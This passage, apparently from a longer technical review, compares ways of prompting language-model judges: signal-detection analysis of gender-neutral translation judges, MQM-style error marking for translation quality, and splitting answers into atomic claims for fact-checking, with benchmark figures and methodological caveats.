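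On a balanced test set, a judge is most accurate when its threshold, c, is 0, and its accuracy is then the share of the standard normal distribution below d′/2. For a d′ of 0.31, that is 56%. Correcting the default answer alone could therefore account for about five of the 25 points that Qwen 2.5 72B gained.

GPT-4o improved on both classes, which is evidence of better discrimination even without the equal-variance assumption. Moving the threshold alone can only trade one kind of error for the other, because it makes a judge call more texts GENDERED in both classes or fewer in both. GPT-4o's c moved further from 0, so it leaned slightly more towards GENDERED with phrase marks than without. It also improved on both classes in German and Spanish, whether or not it saw the source.

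Piergentili and colleagues attribute the gains to label-only judges defaulting to GENDERED because they fail to recognise neutral phrases. This explanation fits the Qwen models, Mistral Small and the DeepSeek distillation, but not GPT-4o on Italian, where most of the gain came from gendered translations that it had previously labelled NEUTRAL. A more thorough search for gendered words would produce that pattern.

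For the other three judges, c barely moved while d′ rose by 0.6 to 0.8. With ideal thresholds, their label-only accuracies would have been about 68% for Qwen 2.5 32B, 60% for Mistral Small and 62% for the distillation. With phrase marks and no threshold adjustment, the judges reached 70%, 67% and 66%. The margin for Qwen 2.5 32B is small and could disappear if the two curves have different spreads.

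The same judge's default answer may differ between groups of inputs. The translations fall into two groups, depending on whether the English source contains a gender cue such as "Madam". GPT-4o saw only the Italian, yet with the label-only prompt it leaned towards GENDERED in the group with cues (c = −0.86) and towards NEUTRAL in the group without them (c = 0.46). Phrase marks raised d′ from 1.87 to 2.65 in the group with cues and from 1.56 to 2.37 in the group without them, so the overall gain does not come from pooling the two groups.

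### Machine translations

The results are different for the 1,080 Italian machine translations. This table uses the published precision and recall for judges that saw only the translation.

| Judge | Gendered texts labelled correctly | Neutral texts labelled correctly | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 52.6 | 96.2 → 93.8 | 0.97 → 1.60 | 1.29 → 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 98.8 → 45.6 | 7.6 → 88.4 | 0.83 → 1.08 | −1.85 → 0.65 |
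| Mistral Small | 73.8 → 59.1 | 52.0 → 70.4 | 0.69 → 0.77 | −0.29 → 0.15 |
| DeepSeek distillation | 77.1 → 58.2 | 29.2 → 51.6 | 0.19 → 0.25 | −0.64 → −0.08 |

Only GPT-4o became clearly better at telling the classes apart. Qwen 2.5 72B's F1 for NEUTRAL rose from 14% to 83%, but mostly because it switched from one default label to the other. Its d′ rose by just 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.2. Mistral Small's F1 gain of 11 points and the DeepSeek distillation's gain of 19 points also come almost entirely from a changed default. Qwen 2.5 32B is missing because its published precision with phrase marks is inconsistent with its F1 score, but its d′ stays between 0.3 and 0.4 whichever figure is used.

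The two judges whose F1 fell when they also saw the source became stricter, but their discrimination did not get worse. Mistral Small's d′ was 0.78 with and without marks, and the distilled model's went from 0.22 to 0.24.

One likely reason for the contrast with human translations is that many gendered machine translations may contain only one or two gendered words, which a judge cannot mark if it doesn't spot them.

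The difficulty of the texts also affects c. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that c depends on a benchmark's mix of examples, so values from different test sets are not comparable. GPT-4o's c was −0.13 on the human translations and 1.29 on the machine translations. Its threshold may have been the same for both, with weaker evidence of gender in the machine translations.

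A default label cannot explain GPT-4o's d′ of −0.55 with the source and the label-only Italian prompt. Laubrock (2026) notes in *Represented but misread* that a bias towards one answer shifts the threshold for all texts alike, so a d′ below zero means that the judge orders the evidence the wrong way round. This makes a fault in the prompt or its examples more plausible.

### Sorting evidence before judging a claim

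An experiment with newer models shows how a list written before the verdict can shift the default. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judges factual claims with evidence and asked them to choose between SUPPORTS, REFUTES, NOT ENOUGH INFO and CONFLICTING. Only CONFLICTING is correct if the evidence contains both material support and material refutation. One of the claims is that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models returned REFUTES with an average confidence of 0.96.

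The main sample has 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. The evidence conflicts in 150 of them, points one way in 100, and is insufficient in 35. Xu supplied the dataset's own evidence, so a failed search could not cause a judge to miss the other side. The ordinary prompt requires one to three sentences of reasoning before the verdict, so the baseline is not a label-only judge.

In the decompose-first condition, the judge lists the items of evidence that support the claim and those that refute it, without seeing the possible verdicts. Then, in a new conversation, it receives the claim, the evidence and its own list, and gives a verdict under the same instructions as before. The table shows both error rates, in per cent, without and with the list.

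| Judge | One-sided verdict although the evidence conflicts | CONFLICTING although the evidence points one way |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3 → 18.0 | 9.0 → 20.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2 → 22.1 | 5.1 → 8.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3 → 38.9 | 4.0 → 4.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6 → 25.0 | 18.0 → 13.0 |

With the list, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer unauthorised one-sided verdicts (down from 44 to 27 of the 150 conflicting claims) but 11 more unauthorised CONFLICTING labels (up from 9 to 20 of the 100 one-sided claims). Xu concludes that this judge moved its whole label distribution towards CONFLICTING rather than discriminating better. gpt-oss-120b avoided 14 one-sided verdicts without adding any false conflicts, which Xu regards as the only unambiguous gain in discrimination.

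A rough calculation of d′ supports Xu's reading. It counts every verdict other than SUPPORTS or REFUTES on a conflicting claim as a hit, and every CONFLICTING verdict on a one-sided claim as a false alarm. GPT-5.6 Terra's d′ went from 1.9 to 1.8 while its c fell from 0.4 to about 0. Claude Sonnet 5's d′ stayed at 2.2, and gpt-oss-120b's rose from 1.8 to 2.0. These figures don't prove Xu's reading, because there are so few one-sided claims that each d′ has a standard error of at least 0.2.

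Whether GPT-5.6 Terra's shift is an improvement depends on the class balance. The sample contains more conflicting than one-sided claims, so the judge made six fewer errors overall. The full AVeriTeC development set, however, has only 38 conflicting claims and 427 one-sided ones. At the same error rates, the list would prevent about four unauthorised one-sided verdicts there but add about 47 false conflicts.

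The list also often failed to affect the verdict. In 18 of the 27 cases where GPT-5.6 Terra still gave a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence, its list included items for the other side. An any-violation rule makes this mismatch less likely, because the judge does not have to decide whether a listed item is important enough to count.

The gold labels are also uncertain. Two readers applied the same written guidelines to 20 trial claims. One marked three as conflicting and the other marked two, with no overlap. Some of the 11 additional CONFLICTING labels may therefore be defensible.

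### What a fair comparison has to report

A comparison of prompts should give the error rate for each class, because overall accuracy can hide large changes. The longest prompt that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tried barely changed overall accuracy. But on the questions where their judges nearly agreed, it cut wrong acceptances from about 33 to 20 and raised wrong rejections from 14 to 139.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the accuracies for the two classes, since the result does not depend on how common each class is. In one of their examples, 8.3% of the texts break a rule. A judge that finds 57% of the violations has higher ordinary accuracy than one that finds 76%, but the second judge has higher balanced accuracy.

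Collot and colleagues also show that the difference a judge measures between two systems equals the real difference multiplied by H − F. On the Italian human translations, H − F was 0.02 for Qwen 2.5 72B when it gave only a label and 0.51 when it also marked phrases. If one translation system produced gendered text 20 percentage points more often than another, the label-only judge would measure a gap of about 0.4 points and the annotating judge a gap of about 10.

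Balanced accuracy still depends on both how well a model discriminates and which label it gives by default. Dong and colleagues describe two models that decide whether a request calls for a software tool. The models have balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely uses the tool and the other uses it on most requests. Reporting accuracy separately for requests that need the tool and requests that don't shows this difference.

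The comparison also needs a label-only judge with an adjusted threshold. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a score that divides the probability of the YES tokens by the combined probability of the YES and NO tokens. For gender-neutral translation, the equivalent score is the probability of GENDERED divided by the combined probability of both labels. Researchers would choose the threshold on a separate set of labelled texts and apply it to the test set. If this judge performed as well as the annotating judge, marking phrases would only have corrected a bad default answer.

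This score can mislead when a judge doesn't begin with a verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied judges that choose between two responses. Three Qwen3 models did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs, and forcing one from the first token mostly selected whichever response came first. The researchers recommend reporting how often a judge begins with a verdict without being forced to.

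The score also works poorly for a judge that writes something before the verdict. In 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b, Xu found that the chosen verdict always had a probability of at least 0.99998, because the preceding sentences had already determined it. One alternative is to run the annotating judge several times and count how often it answers GENDERED. Both judges would need the same sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. Cacioli (2026) found in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that temperature changes both discrimination and the threshold.

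Piergentili and colleagues did not test a label-only judge with an adjusted threshold. The calculated ceilings, such as 56% for Qwen 2.5 72B, are only a substitute for that test, and they depend on the equal-variance assumption.

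## Marking translation errors before scoring quality

Two years before Piergentili and colleagues marked gendered phrases, researchers evaluating machine translation had judges mark errors before scoring. Several 2023 models ranked translation systems much better this way than when asked for a score directly. Error marking helped less with single translations, and GPT-4, the strongest model they tried, gained little. In this method the judge only lists the errors and a formula turns the list into a score, whereas the gender-neutral prompts have the judge give the verdict itself.

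### From marked errors to a score

Human annotators who follow Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) read each segment (one or more sentences) next to its source and mark up to five errors, but never write a score. *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) reprints guidelines that call for narrow spans, so two mistranslated words in one sentence count as two errors. If a translation is too garbled to mark errors separately, the annotator marks the whole segment as a "non-translation".

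Each error receives a category and a severity. The main categories are accuracy (such as a mistranslation or an omission), fluency (such as grammar or punctuation), terminology, style and locale convention (such as the format of a date or price). The severity is major or minor, and the annotator chooses it independently of the category. Fixed weights then give the penalty for each error:

| Error | Penalty |
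|---|---|
| Major, non-translation | 25 |
| Major, any other category | 5 |
| Minor, punctuation | 0.1 |
| Minor, any other category | 1 |

The penalties for a segment add up to between 0 and 25. Researchers average these totals across annotators and often put a minus sign in front, so that a higher score means a better translation.

A short example comes from Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models*. A Chinese sentence politely asks about an order, and the human reference translation is "May I ask what the status of the order is now?" A machine translation system produced "Please ask, what is the order situation now?" The annotator marked "Please ask" as a major mistranslation and "situation" as a minor error of style, so the score is:

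−(5 × 1 + 1 × 1) = −6

An annotator who rated "Please ask" a minor error would have scored the translation −2. The score therefore depends on judging severity correctly as well as finding the errors, and professionals often disagree. Lu and colleagues cite pairwise agreement of 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, which is still better than in schemes where people give only a score.

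### Three prompts from 2023

The usual baseline is GEMBA, a label-only prompt that Kocmi and Federmann introduced in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023). The judge reads the source and the translation, sometimes with a reference translation, and writes only a number as its label. In one version, the score runs from 0 ("No meaning preserved") to 100 ("Perfect meaning and grammar"). Kocmi and Federmann suggested MQM-style prompts as a possible improvement, and three such prompts followed within the year.

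Error Analysis Prompting uses two queries. In reply to the first, the judge lists the major and minor errors as numbered items, after seeing one worked example in the same language pair. In reply to the second, it writes two numbers, the count of major errors and the count of minor ones. Code then computes the score:

score = −(w × major errors + minor errors)

Lu and colleagues set the weight w separately for each model, at 6 for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. The translation about the order would score −7 with a weight of 6 and −11 with a weight of 10.

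AutoMQM, which Fernandes and colleagues developed, needs one query. The judge quotes each faulty span and adds its severity and category. For the example, the complete output would be:

```
"Please ask" - major/accuracy; "situation" - minor/style
```

Code applies the MQM weights to this list. Without worked examples, the judges' lists were uninformative or hard to parse, so the prompt includes translations that human annotators had marked. Performance rose as examples were added, up to four, and then levelled off.

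*GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) also needs only one query. It uses the same three worked examples for every language pair, so the prompt is easy to apply to a new pair. The judge is given no reference translation. It labels each error critical, major or minor, and code deducts 25, 5 or 1 points respectively. A critical error is one that prevents the reader from understanding the text.

### Ranking systems and ranking single translations

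Most of the comparisons use data from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which holds a yearly contest for evaluation methods. There are two common ways to compare a judge with human annotators.

At the system level, researchers average a judge's scores for each translation system over a thousand or more segments, then report the share of system pairs that the judge ranks in the same order as the human scores. At the segment level, they compare different translations of the same sentence and give credit for the right order and for correctly recognised ties. Random answers would score about 33% at this level. A judge can do well at the system level and poorly at the segment level because many of its mistakes on individual sentences cancel out in the average.

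The next table gives both measures as percentages for judges that saw a reference translation. The number before each arrow is for direct scoring, and the number after it is for the same model with error marking. The first three rows come from Lu and colleagues and the last two from Fernandes and colleagues, whose system-level figures cover two language pairs instead of three.

| Judge | Error-marking prompt | Systems | English–German segments | Chinese–English segments |
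|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Error Analysis Prompting | 86.5 → 91.2 | 55.2 → 56.7 | 48.2 → 50.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Error Analysis Prompting | 74.1 → 85.4 | 53.7 → 55.2 | 45.4 → 50.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Error Analysis Prompting | 69.7 → 84.0 | 54.8 → 53.8 | 46.7 → 48.2 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | AutoMQM | 86.4 → 87.6 | 56.3 → 59.1 | 51.1 → 51.8 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | AutoMQM | 86.4 → 84.0 | 56.8 → 59.2 | 49.3 → 48.4 |

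The system-level gains are largest for Llama 2 and Mixtral, which were poor at direct scoring. This resembles the gender-neutral experiment, where marking phrases most helped the judges that did badly without the marks. The changes for the two PaLM 2 models are too small to mean much. Of the 169 pairs formed by 13 German and 14 English systems, Unicorn ranked two more correctly and the smaller Bison four fewer. Without a reference translation, both improved, by five and six pairs.

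Marking errors first gives GPT-4 no clear system-level gain either. On the 2022 WMT data, GEMBA-MQM ordered 89.4% of the pairs correctly, while direct scoring with GPT-4 reached 89.8% with a reference and 87.6% without one. GEMBA-MQM ranked systems best on the unseen data of the 2023 contest, with 96.5%, but the published ranking doesn't include direct scoring with the same model, so we can't tell how much the marks contributed.

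At the segment level, most gains were between one and five points. Metrics trained on human ratings still scored higher. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, one such metric, MetricX-XXL, scored 60.4% on English–German and 54.4% on Chinese–English. They also tested GPT-4 on 600 Chinese–English segments, where error marking raised its rank correlation with human scores only from 0.449 to 0.460.

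The results are better by Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. On Chinese–English segments it rose from 0.25 to 0.42 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.02 to 0.39 for Llama 2. Part of this gain may come from how the scores are distributed. MQM scores include a few large penalties, and a judge that adds up similar penalties will produce a similar spread. Kocmi and Federmann caution that Pearson correlation is sensitive to such outliers. Direct scores are distributed quite differently, because models tend to repeat a few round numbers. Fernandes and colleagues found that PaLM models almost always answered with values such as 0, 50, 90 or 95.

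### How much the marks themselves contribute

The methods in these comparisons differ in more than whether the model marks errors. GEMBA's direct-scoring prompt contains no worked examples, while all three error-marking prompts contain translations with marked errors. For AutoMQM, Fernandes and colleagues tried 100 sets of examples at each size and reported results for the best, which somewhat overstates the method's performance. With Bison, most sets came within 0.05 of the best Pearson correlation. That 0.05 margin is larger than Unicorn's gain on English–German with a reference (from 0.40 to 0.43) but smaller than its gain on Chinese–English (from 0.35 to 0.44).

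Adding scored examples to the direct prompt almost never helped. The judges copied the numbers. After one example with a score of 79, which Bison had never given before, 79 became its most common answer. Judges seem to learn something from marked errors that they don't learn from scores. But none of these studies included a control in which a judge sees the marked examples and writes only a score.

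Lu and colleagues tested having the judge identify and count the errors in a single reply. System-level accuracy fell from 85.4% to 56.9% for Llama 2 and from 84.0% to 60.2% for Mixtral, well below direct scoring. They suggest that separate queries let the model concentrate on one task at a time. The combined prompt also has a simpler flaw. It asks for the errors but ends with an instruction to output only two numbers, so some replies may have contained no list. When code rather than the model counted the listed errors, accuracy stayed within about a point of the two-query version for all three models.

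The choice of permitted error categories can determine whether error marking beats direct scoring. An early version of GEMBA-MQM included locale convention, and GPT-3.5 put 32% of the errors it marked in that category. In one case it marked "Euros" as an error in a correct translation of a Czech sentence about an admission price. After Kocmi and Federmann removed the category, about half of these errors reappeared under other names and the rest disappeared. Accuracy rose from 81.3% to 83.0% on Microsoft's own Czech and German data but fell from 89.8% to 86.5% on the WMT data. Direct scoring with GPT-3.5 reached 86.5% or 86.9% on the WMT data, so error marking beat it there only when locale convention was included.

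*Lost in the Source Language* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an independent comparison, also had mixed results. AutoMQM outperformed direct scoring with GPT-3.5 but not with Llama 2. When GPT-3.5 saw the source and no reference, its rank correlation on Chinese–English segments was 0.289 with AutoMQM and 0.188 with direct scores. For Llama 2 70B it was 0.169 with AutoMQM and 0.219 with direct scores. The two Llama figures are not fully comparable, because the chat model could not follow AutoMQM's format and Huang and colleagues used the base model for it. Lu and colleagues, who saw large gains with Llama 2, used a version with extra training on translation data.

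### Keeping only the errors that matter

Judges often mark things that are not errors. In *MQM-APE*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried to remove these marks before computing the score. The judge first lists errors with the GEMBA-MQM prompt. For each error, the same model then edits the translation to correct it, for example by replacing the wrong name "Jerry" with "Mike". The model then compares the edited translation with the unedited one, in both orders because models can favour a position. If the edit is not an improvement, code drops the error.

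The filter raised system-level accuracy for seven of eight open models and left it unchanged for Mixtral 8x7B. Llama 3 8B gained the most, from 77.4% to 83.2%. Segment-level accuracy rose for all eight, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on average across three language pairs. Some gains were much larger on translations from English into four Indian languages, such as a rise from 23.0% to 37.4% for Qwen1.5 14B.

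This experiment helps explain why marks help, because the filter changes only which errors count towards the score, while the original list and the formula stay the same. When the researchers discarded errors at random instead, segment-level accuracy fell for every model. The content of the marks therefore matters, and a judge would not do as well by writing any text of similar length before its score. However, the study did not test direct scoring, so it does not show how much better the filtered list is than a plain score.

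The filter takes a fair amount of compute. For each segment, the judge writes about 47 tokens to list the errors and another 109 to edit and compare. A small trained metric can do the comparing instead, with similar results. Most of the discarded errors were minor.

### Whether judges use the source sentence

A fluent translation can be completely wrong, and a judge without a reference can detect this only by reading the source. To test whether judges use the source, Huang and colleagues gave them the translation alone, with the source, with a reference, or with both. In direct scoring, GPT-3.5 ranked 75.9% of system pairs correctly from the translations alone, probably because fluent systems also tend to be accurate. The source raised this to 87.6% and a reference to 89.1%.

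Seeing the source text often made smaller models worse judges. When there was no reference, adding the source lowered system-level accuracy for Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. All five judges did worse with the source and a reference than with the reference alone.

Marking errors did not fix the judges' poor use of the source. With AutoMQM, GPT-3.5 again did best with a reference and no source. Huang and colleagues also gave judges the source and 50 German translations with serious errors, such as a wrong number or a missing negation. GPT-3.5 fully identified 55% of these errors and Llama 2 70B identified 75%, but both also marked much correct text. GPT-4o used the source better when it marked gendered phrases, but its prompt required it to check each phrase against the source, whereas the AutoMQM prompt only requires a judge to mark errors.

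Larger reasoning models do not seem to have this weakness. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the GEMBA-MQM method with DeepSeek-R1, QwQ 32B from the Qwen family, and two small models trained on R1's output. The table gives the average of system-level and segment-level agreement with human annotators on WMT data from 2024, in per cent.

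| Judge | Source only | Reference only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.8 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 68.3 | 66.9 | 67.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 61.1 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 54.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 |

The two large models did best with the source alone, while the two small ones did best with the reference alone. Zhan and colleagues point out that the human annotators also worked from the source without a reference. A reference can also mislead if it is a poor translation or is just worded differently.

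### Reasoning models and recent WMT results

A reasoning model can look for errors in its own way before it lists them. Zhan and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on the error-marking task, and the reasoning models did worse in nearly half of the settings. The typical length of their reasoning hardly changed with the difficulty of the translation. The models also marked errors in translations that human annotators considered flawless.

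At the segment level on English–Spanish, all four reasoning models scored exactly 68.0% whatever input they were given, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word-matching metric BLEU. This is probably because a metric gets 68.0% by rating every pair of translations as a tie. The two small models have similarly constant scores in the other two language pairs, which suggests that their scores for single translations were almost useless.

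Zhan and colleagues then trained the models to list the errors with their severities and then work out the score, instead of reasoning freely. They built about 12,000 training examples from human MQM annotations and called the result ThinMQM. QwQ's average agreement rose from 68.3% to 72.2%, slightly ahead of the trained metric xCOMET at 71.9%, and its reasoning became about 35 times shorter. The 7B model rose from 61.1% to 69.8%. A short, structured list did better than long free reasoning, but the training also calibrated the models to human annotators' strictness. Zhan and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to this calibration, especially on translations without errors. They did not train a model on the scores alone, which would have shown what the list adds.

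The 2025 WMT contest confirmed the split between systems and segments. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), large language models were strong at ranking systems, but reference-based baseline metrics outperformed them on segments. Every method still had difficulty finding the errors themselves. The findings of the WMT26 evaluation task, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

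*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) is the most recent detailed study of error-marking judges. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 with MQM and with Error Span Annotation, in which the annotator marks each error and its severity, then assigns a score directly. On one standard MQM test set, Gemini's scores for Chinese–English agreed with human scores about as well as two humans agree with each other. In every other case, the models agreed with humans less than humans agreed with each other, and even agreement between humans was well below the usual threshold for tentative conclusions.

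The models had particular trouble with minor errors. Almaghout and colleagues note that minor errors increasingly determine which system is better, because good systems now make few major ones. Error marking may therefore become less useful for ranking the best systems unless judges get better at detecting minor errors.

Both schemes in this study involve marked errors, so the study does not measure the gain over plain scoring. There still seems to be no direct comparison of error marking and plain scoring on models released in 2026. The small gains with GPT-4 in 2023 are a reason to expect little gain with stronger models, but a test is still needed.

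### Why a computed score differs from a yes-or-no verdict

These results carry over only in part to a judge that writes GENDERED or NEUTRAL, because a model that writes its own verdict can disregard the errors it listed. This may matter little for capable models. When Zhan and colleagues let QwQ write the score from its own list of errors instead of computing it with a formula, average agreement went from 68.3% to 68.1%. But a similar average does not rule out individual verdicts that contradict the list.

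Direct scorers that repeat a few round numbers cannot separate a good translation from a slightly better one, but a sum of penalties can. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a finer scale rather than better detection of errors. A yes-or-no verdict cannot gain in this way because it has only two values.

The gold scores in most of these studies come from the same formula that the judges use. A judge that marks errors therefore imitates the procedure behind the human scores, which gives it an advantage over one that rates the translation as a whole. Kocmi and Federmann tested GEMBA-MQM on a large Microsoft collection in which people had rated whole translations, but they did not report results for direct scoring on it. The gold labels for the gender-neutral translations are not derived from phrase marks.

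The translation studies are cleaner evidence in one respect, because a uniform shift in strictness does not change the order of the systems. Such a shift therefore cannot explain why Llama 2 and Mixtral became much better at ranking them.

For the same reason, a good ranking is weak evidence that a judge's yes-or-no verdicts are accurate. A judge that wrongly marked one extra minor error in every translation would rank them just as well, but it would fail every flawless translation under a rule that any error means failure. Llama 2 70B came close to this in the AutoMQM experiment by Huang and colleagues. Given a reference translation, it recognised only 14% of the error-free translations as such, yet its Chinese–English scores had a rank correlation of 0.225 with human scores, not far below the 0.271 from direct scoring.

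Longer texts make a yes-or-no verdict even harder, because each additional sentence is another chance for a false mark. Almaghout and colleagues measured how well annotators agree on which segments contain no errors, in texts that often run to several sentences or paragraphs. The F1 score was 0.10 between humans and at most 0.15 between a model and a human.

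## Splitting answers into claims before judging factual support

Fact-checkers have the same difficulty with long texts as translation judges, because an answer with thirty statements rarely gets all of them right. Many evaluation methods therefore split the answer into atomic claims and check each one against a source. Controlled tests have had mixed results. The results seem to depend more on which text the judge splits, and whether it has to quote evidence for each part, than on the splitting itself.

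### Atomic claims and FActScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) is an influential example of this approach and splits answers into claims called atomic facts. Whole sentences were too coarse to judge because ChatGPT put an average of 4.4 facts into each one, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

For an answer y, let A(y) be the list of its atomic facts. The score is the share of them that a trusted source supports:

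f(y) = (number of supported facts in A(y)) / (number of facts in A(y))

A model's FActScore is the average share of supported facts in its responses, excluding refusals. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators revised a language model's draft lists of the facts in each biography, then checked the facts against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%.

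An any-violation rule would fail nearly all of these biographies, even though some are much better than others. FActScore therefore provided a finer score, like the sum of penalties in MQM, rather than a more accurate verdict. It also measures only precision. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts, since the formula doesn't penalise omissions.

### Four ways to prompt the same judge

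Xinran Zhang (2026), in *A Matched Holistic Rubric Rivals Self-Decomposing Atomic Judges*, tested whether splitting improves the verdict when the judge already has a reference answer. The judge reads a question, the reference and a candidate answer, and labels the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. It does all its work in one call, under one of four prompts:

- **Split the candidate:** list the candidate's claims and check each one against the reference.
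- **Holistic rubric:** assess correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without listing claims.
- **Split the reference:** list the reference's claims and check whether the candidate covers each one.
- **Split both:** do both of these checks.

The test questions come from three datasets. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, ASQA has ambiguous questions whose reference answers cover several readings, and QAMPARI has questions with many correct answers. Zhang took 200 questions from each and paired each question with two candidate answers, for a total of 400 rows per dataset.

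One candidate is always an exact copy of the reference and has the gold label "supported". In TruthfulQA, the other is a wrong answer, labeled "unsupported". In ASQA and QAMPARI, the other contains only the first half of the reference material and is labeled "partially supported". Zhang assigned these labels based on how each candidate was built, without having a person read each row.

Copies are easy to recognise, and every judge labelled at least 94% of them correctly. Almost all the differences between judges come from the other half of the rows, and the table shows the percentage of those rows that each judge labelled correctly.

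| Dataset | Judge | Split the candidate | Holistic rubric | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 80.0 |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 16.0 | 46.5 | 87.0 | 61.0 |
| ASQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.5 | 45.5 | 74.5 | 52.0 |
| QAMPARI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| QAMPARI | GPT-4.1 | 86.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| QAMPARI | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
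| TruthfulQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 93.5 |

Over all 400 ASQA rows, Opus 4.6 was 77.75% accurate when it split the candidate, 85% with the rubric and 97.5% when it split the reference. GPT-4.1 was 56.5%, 72% and 93.25% accurate, in the same order. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. With GPT-4.1, the rubric beat splitting the candidate on 66 questions and lost on five, and splitting the reference beat the rubric on 84 questions and lost on one.

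On QAMPARI, the rubric raised Opus 4.6's overall accuracy from 97.5% to 99.3% and GPT-4.1's from 92.8% to 99.8%. For GPT-4.1, the rubric made no difference on questions with five answers but raised accuracy by 12 points on those with ten or more. On TruthfulQA, splitting the candidate answer worked slightly better, but the difference was statistically reliable only for Gemini.

A fourth judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran only two of the prompts and showed the same pattern. It recognised 43% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it split the candidate answer and 62% when it used the rubric. In an earlier version of the study, the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 showed a difference in the same direction on ASQA, but it was less than two points and could be chance.

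Splitting the candidate also used more tokens on the datasets where it did worse. Counting prompt and output, Opus 4.6 used 803 tokens per call on QAMPARI when it split the candidate and 511 with the rubric. On ASQA the figures were 570 and 493, while on TruthfulQA the rubric used slightly more (365 against 336). Splitting the reference on ASQA gave higher accuracy but used 28% to 29% more tokens than the rubric.

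### Why the candidate's claims cannot reveal an omission

One ASQA question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. According to the reference, work on the bridge started on 28 July 1923, but work on the arch did not begin until 26 October 1928. The candidate gives only the first date, so its gold label is "partially supported". The two ways of splitting produce different lists:

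| Text that the judge splits | Claim | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Construction started on 28 July 1923 | supported |
| Reference | Construction started on 28 July 1923 | covered |
| Reference | Construction of the arch began on 26 October 1928 | missing |

The candidate's only claim is true, so a judge that bases its verdict on the upper list must answer "supported", as Opus 4.6 did. The missing date can appear only in a list of the reference's claims. Opus 4.6 gave the right label when it split the reference, and also when it used the rubric, whose output has a field for missing points.

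Checking the candidate's claims measures precision, and checking the reference's claims measures recall. Every claim in an incomplete ASQA or QAMPARI candidate comes from the reference, so a judge that checked only the candidate's claims would get all of those rows wrong. Opus 4.6 still got 55.5% right on ASQA and 95% on QAMPARI, so it must often have compared the two texts in some other way.

Splitting only the reference has the opposite weakness, because it can miss false claims that the candidate adds. If a candidate gave both dates and added an invented architect, every reference claim would be present, and the list would not include the architect. Zhang's ASQA and QAMPARI rows contain no such candidates, so they make splitting the reference look safer than it is. Splitting both texts should cover both kinds of error, but on ASQA it found fewer omissions than splitting the reference alone,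 perhaps because a longer list of true claims makes the judge more likely to answer "supported".

### Controls for wording, format and length

The prompts differ in more than the instruction to split. The rubric lists completeness as a criterion, while the main prompt for splitting the candidate does not. Neither prompt defines "partially supported". Some of the gap could therefore come from telling the judge that omissions count.

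Zhang tested two more wordings of each prompt on a small part of the data. On ASQA, Opus 4.6 scored 78% with all three prompts that split the candidate answer into claims, and between 88% and 94% with the three rubrics. One of the splitting prompts mentions completeness, but that was evidently not enough to raise the score when the steps and output fields dealt only with the candidate's claims.

Another control kept the rubric's criteria but asked for the output fields of the splitting prompt. Opus 4.6 then scored 80% on ASQA and GPT-4.1 scored 62%. Each score falls between that model's usual results for splitting the candidate and for the rubric on these subsets, so the output format may explain part of the gap. However, the subsets have only about 50 rows, so a six-point difference is three answers.

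Truncated output does not explain the gap. Zhang limited the output to 128, 256 or 512 tokens. Across these limits, Opus 4.6 scored 76% when it split the candidate answer into claims and 86% to 88% when it used the rubric. GPT-4.1 gained only two points from the longest limit when it split the answer and four when it used the rubric.

### When an omission counts as an error

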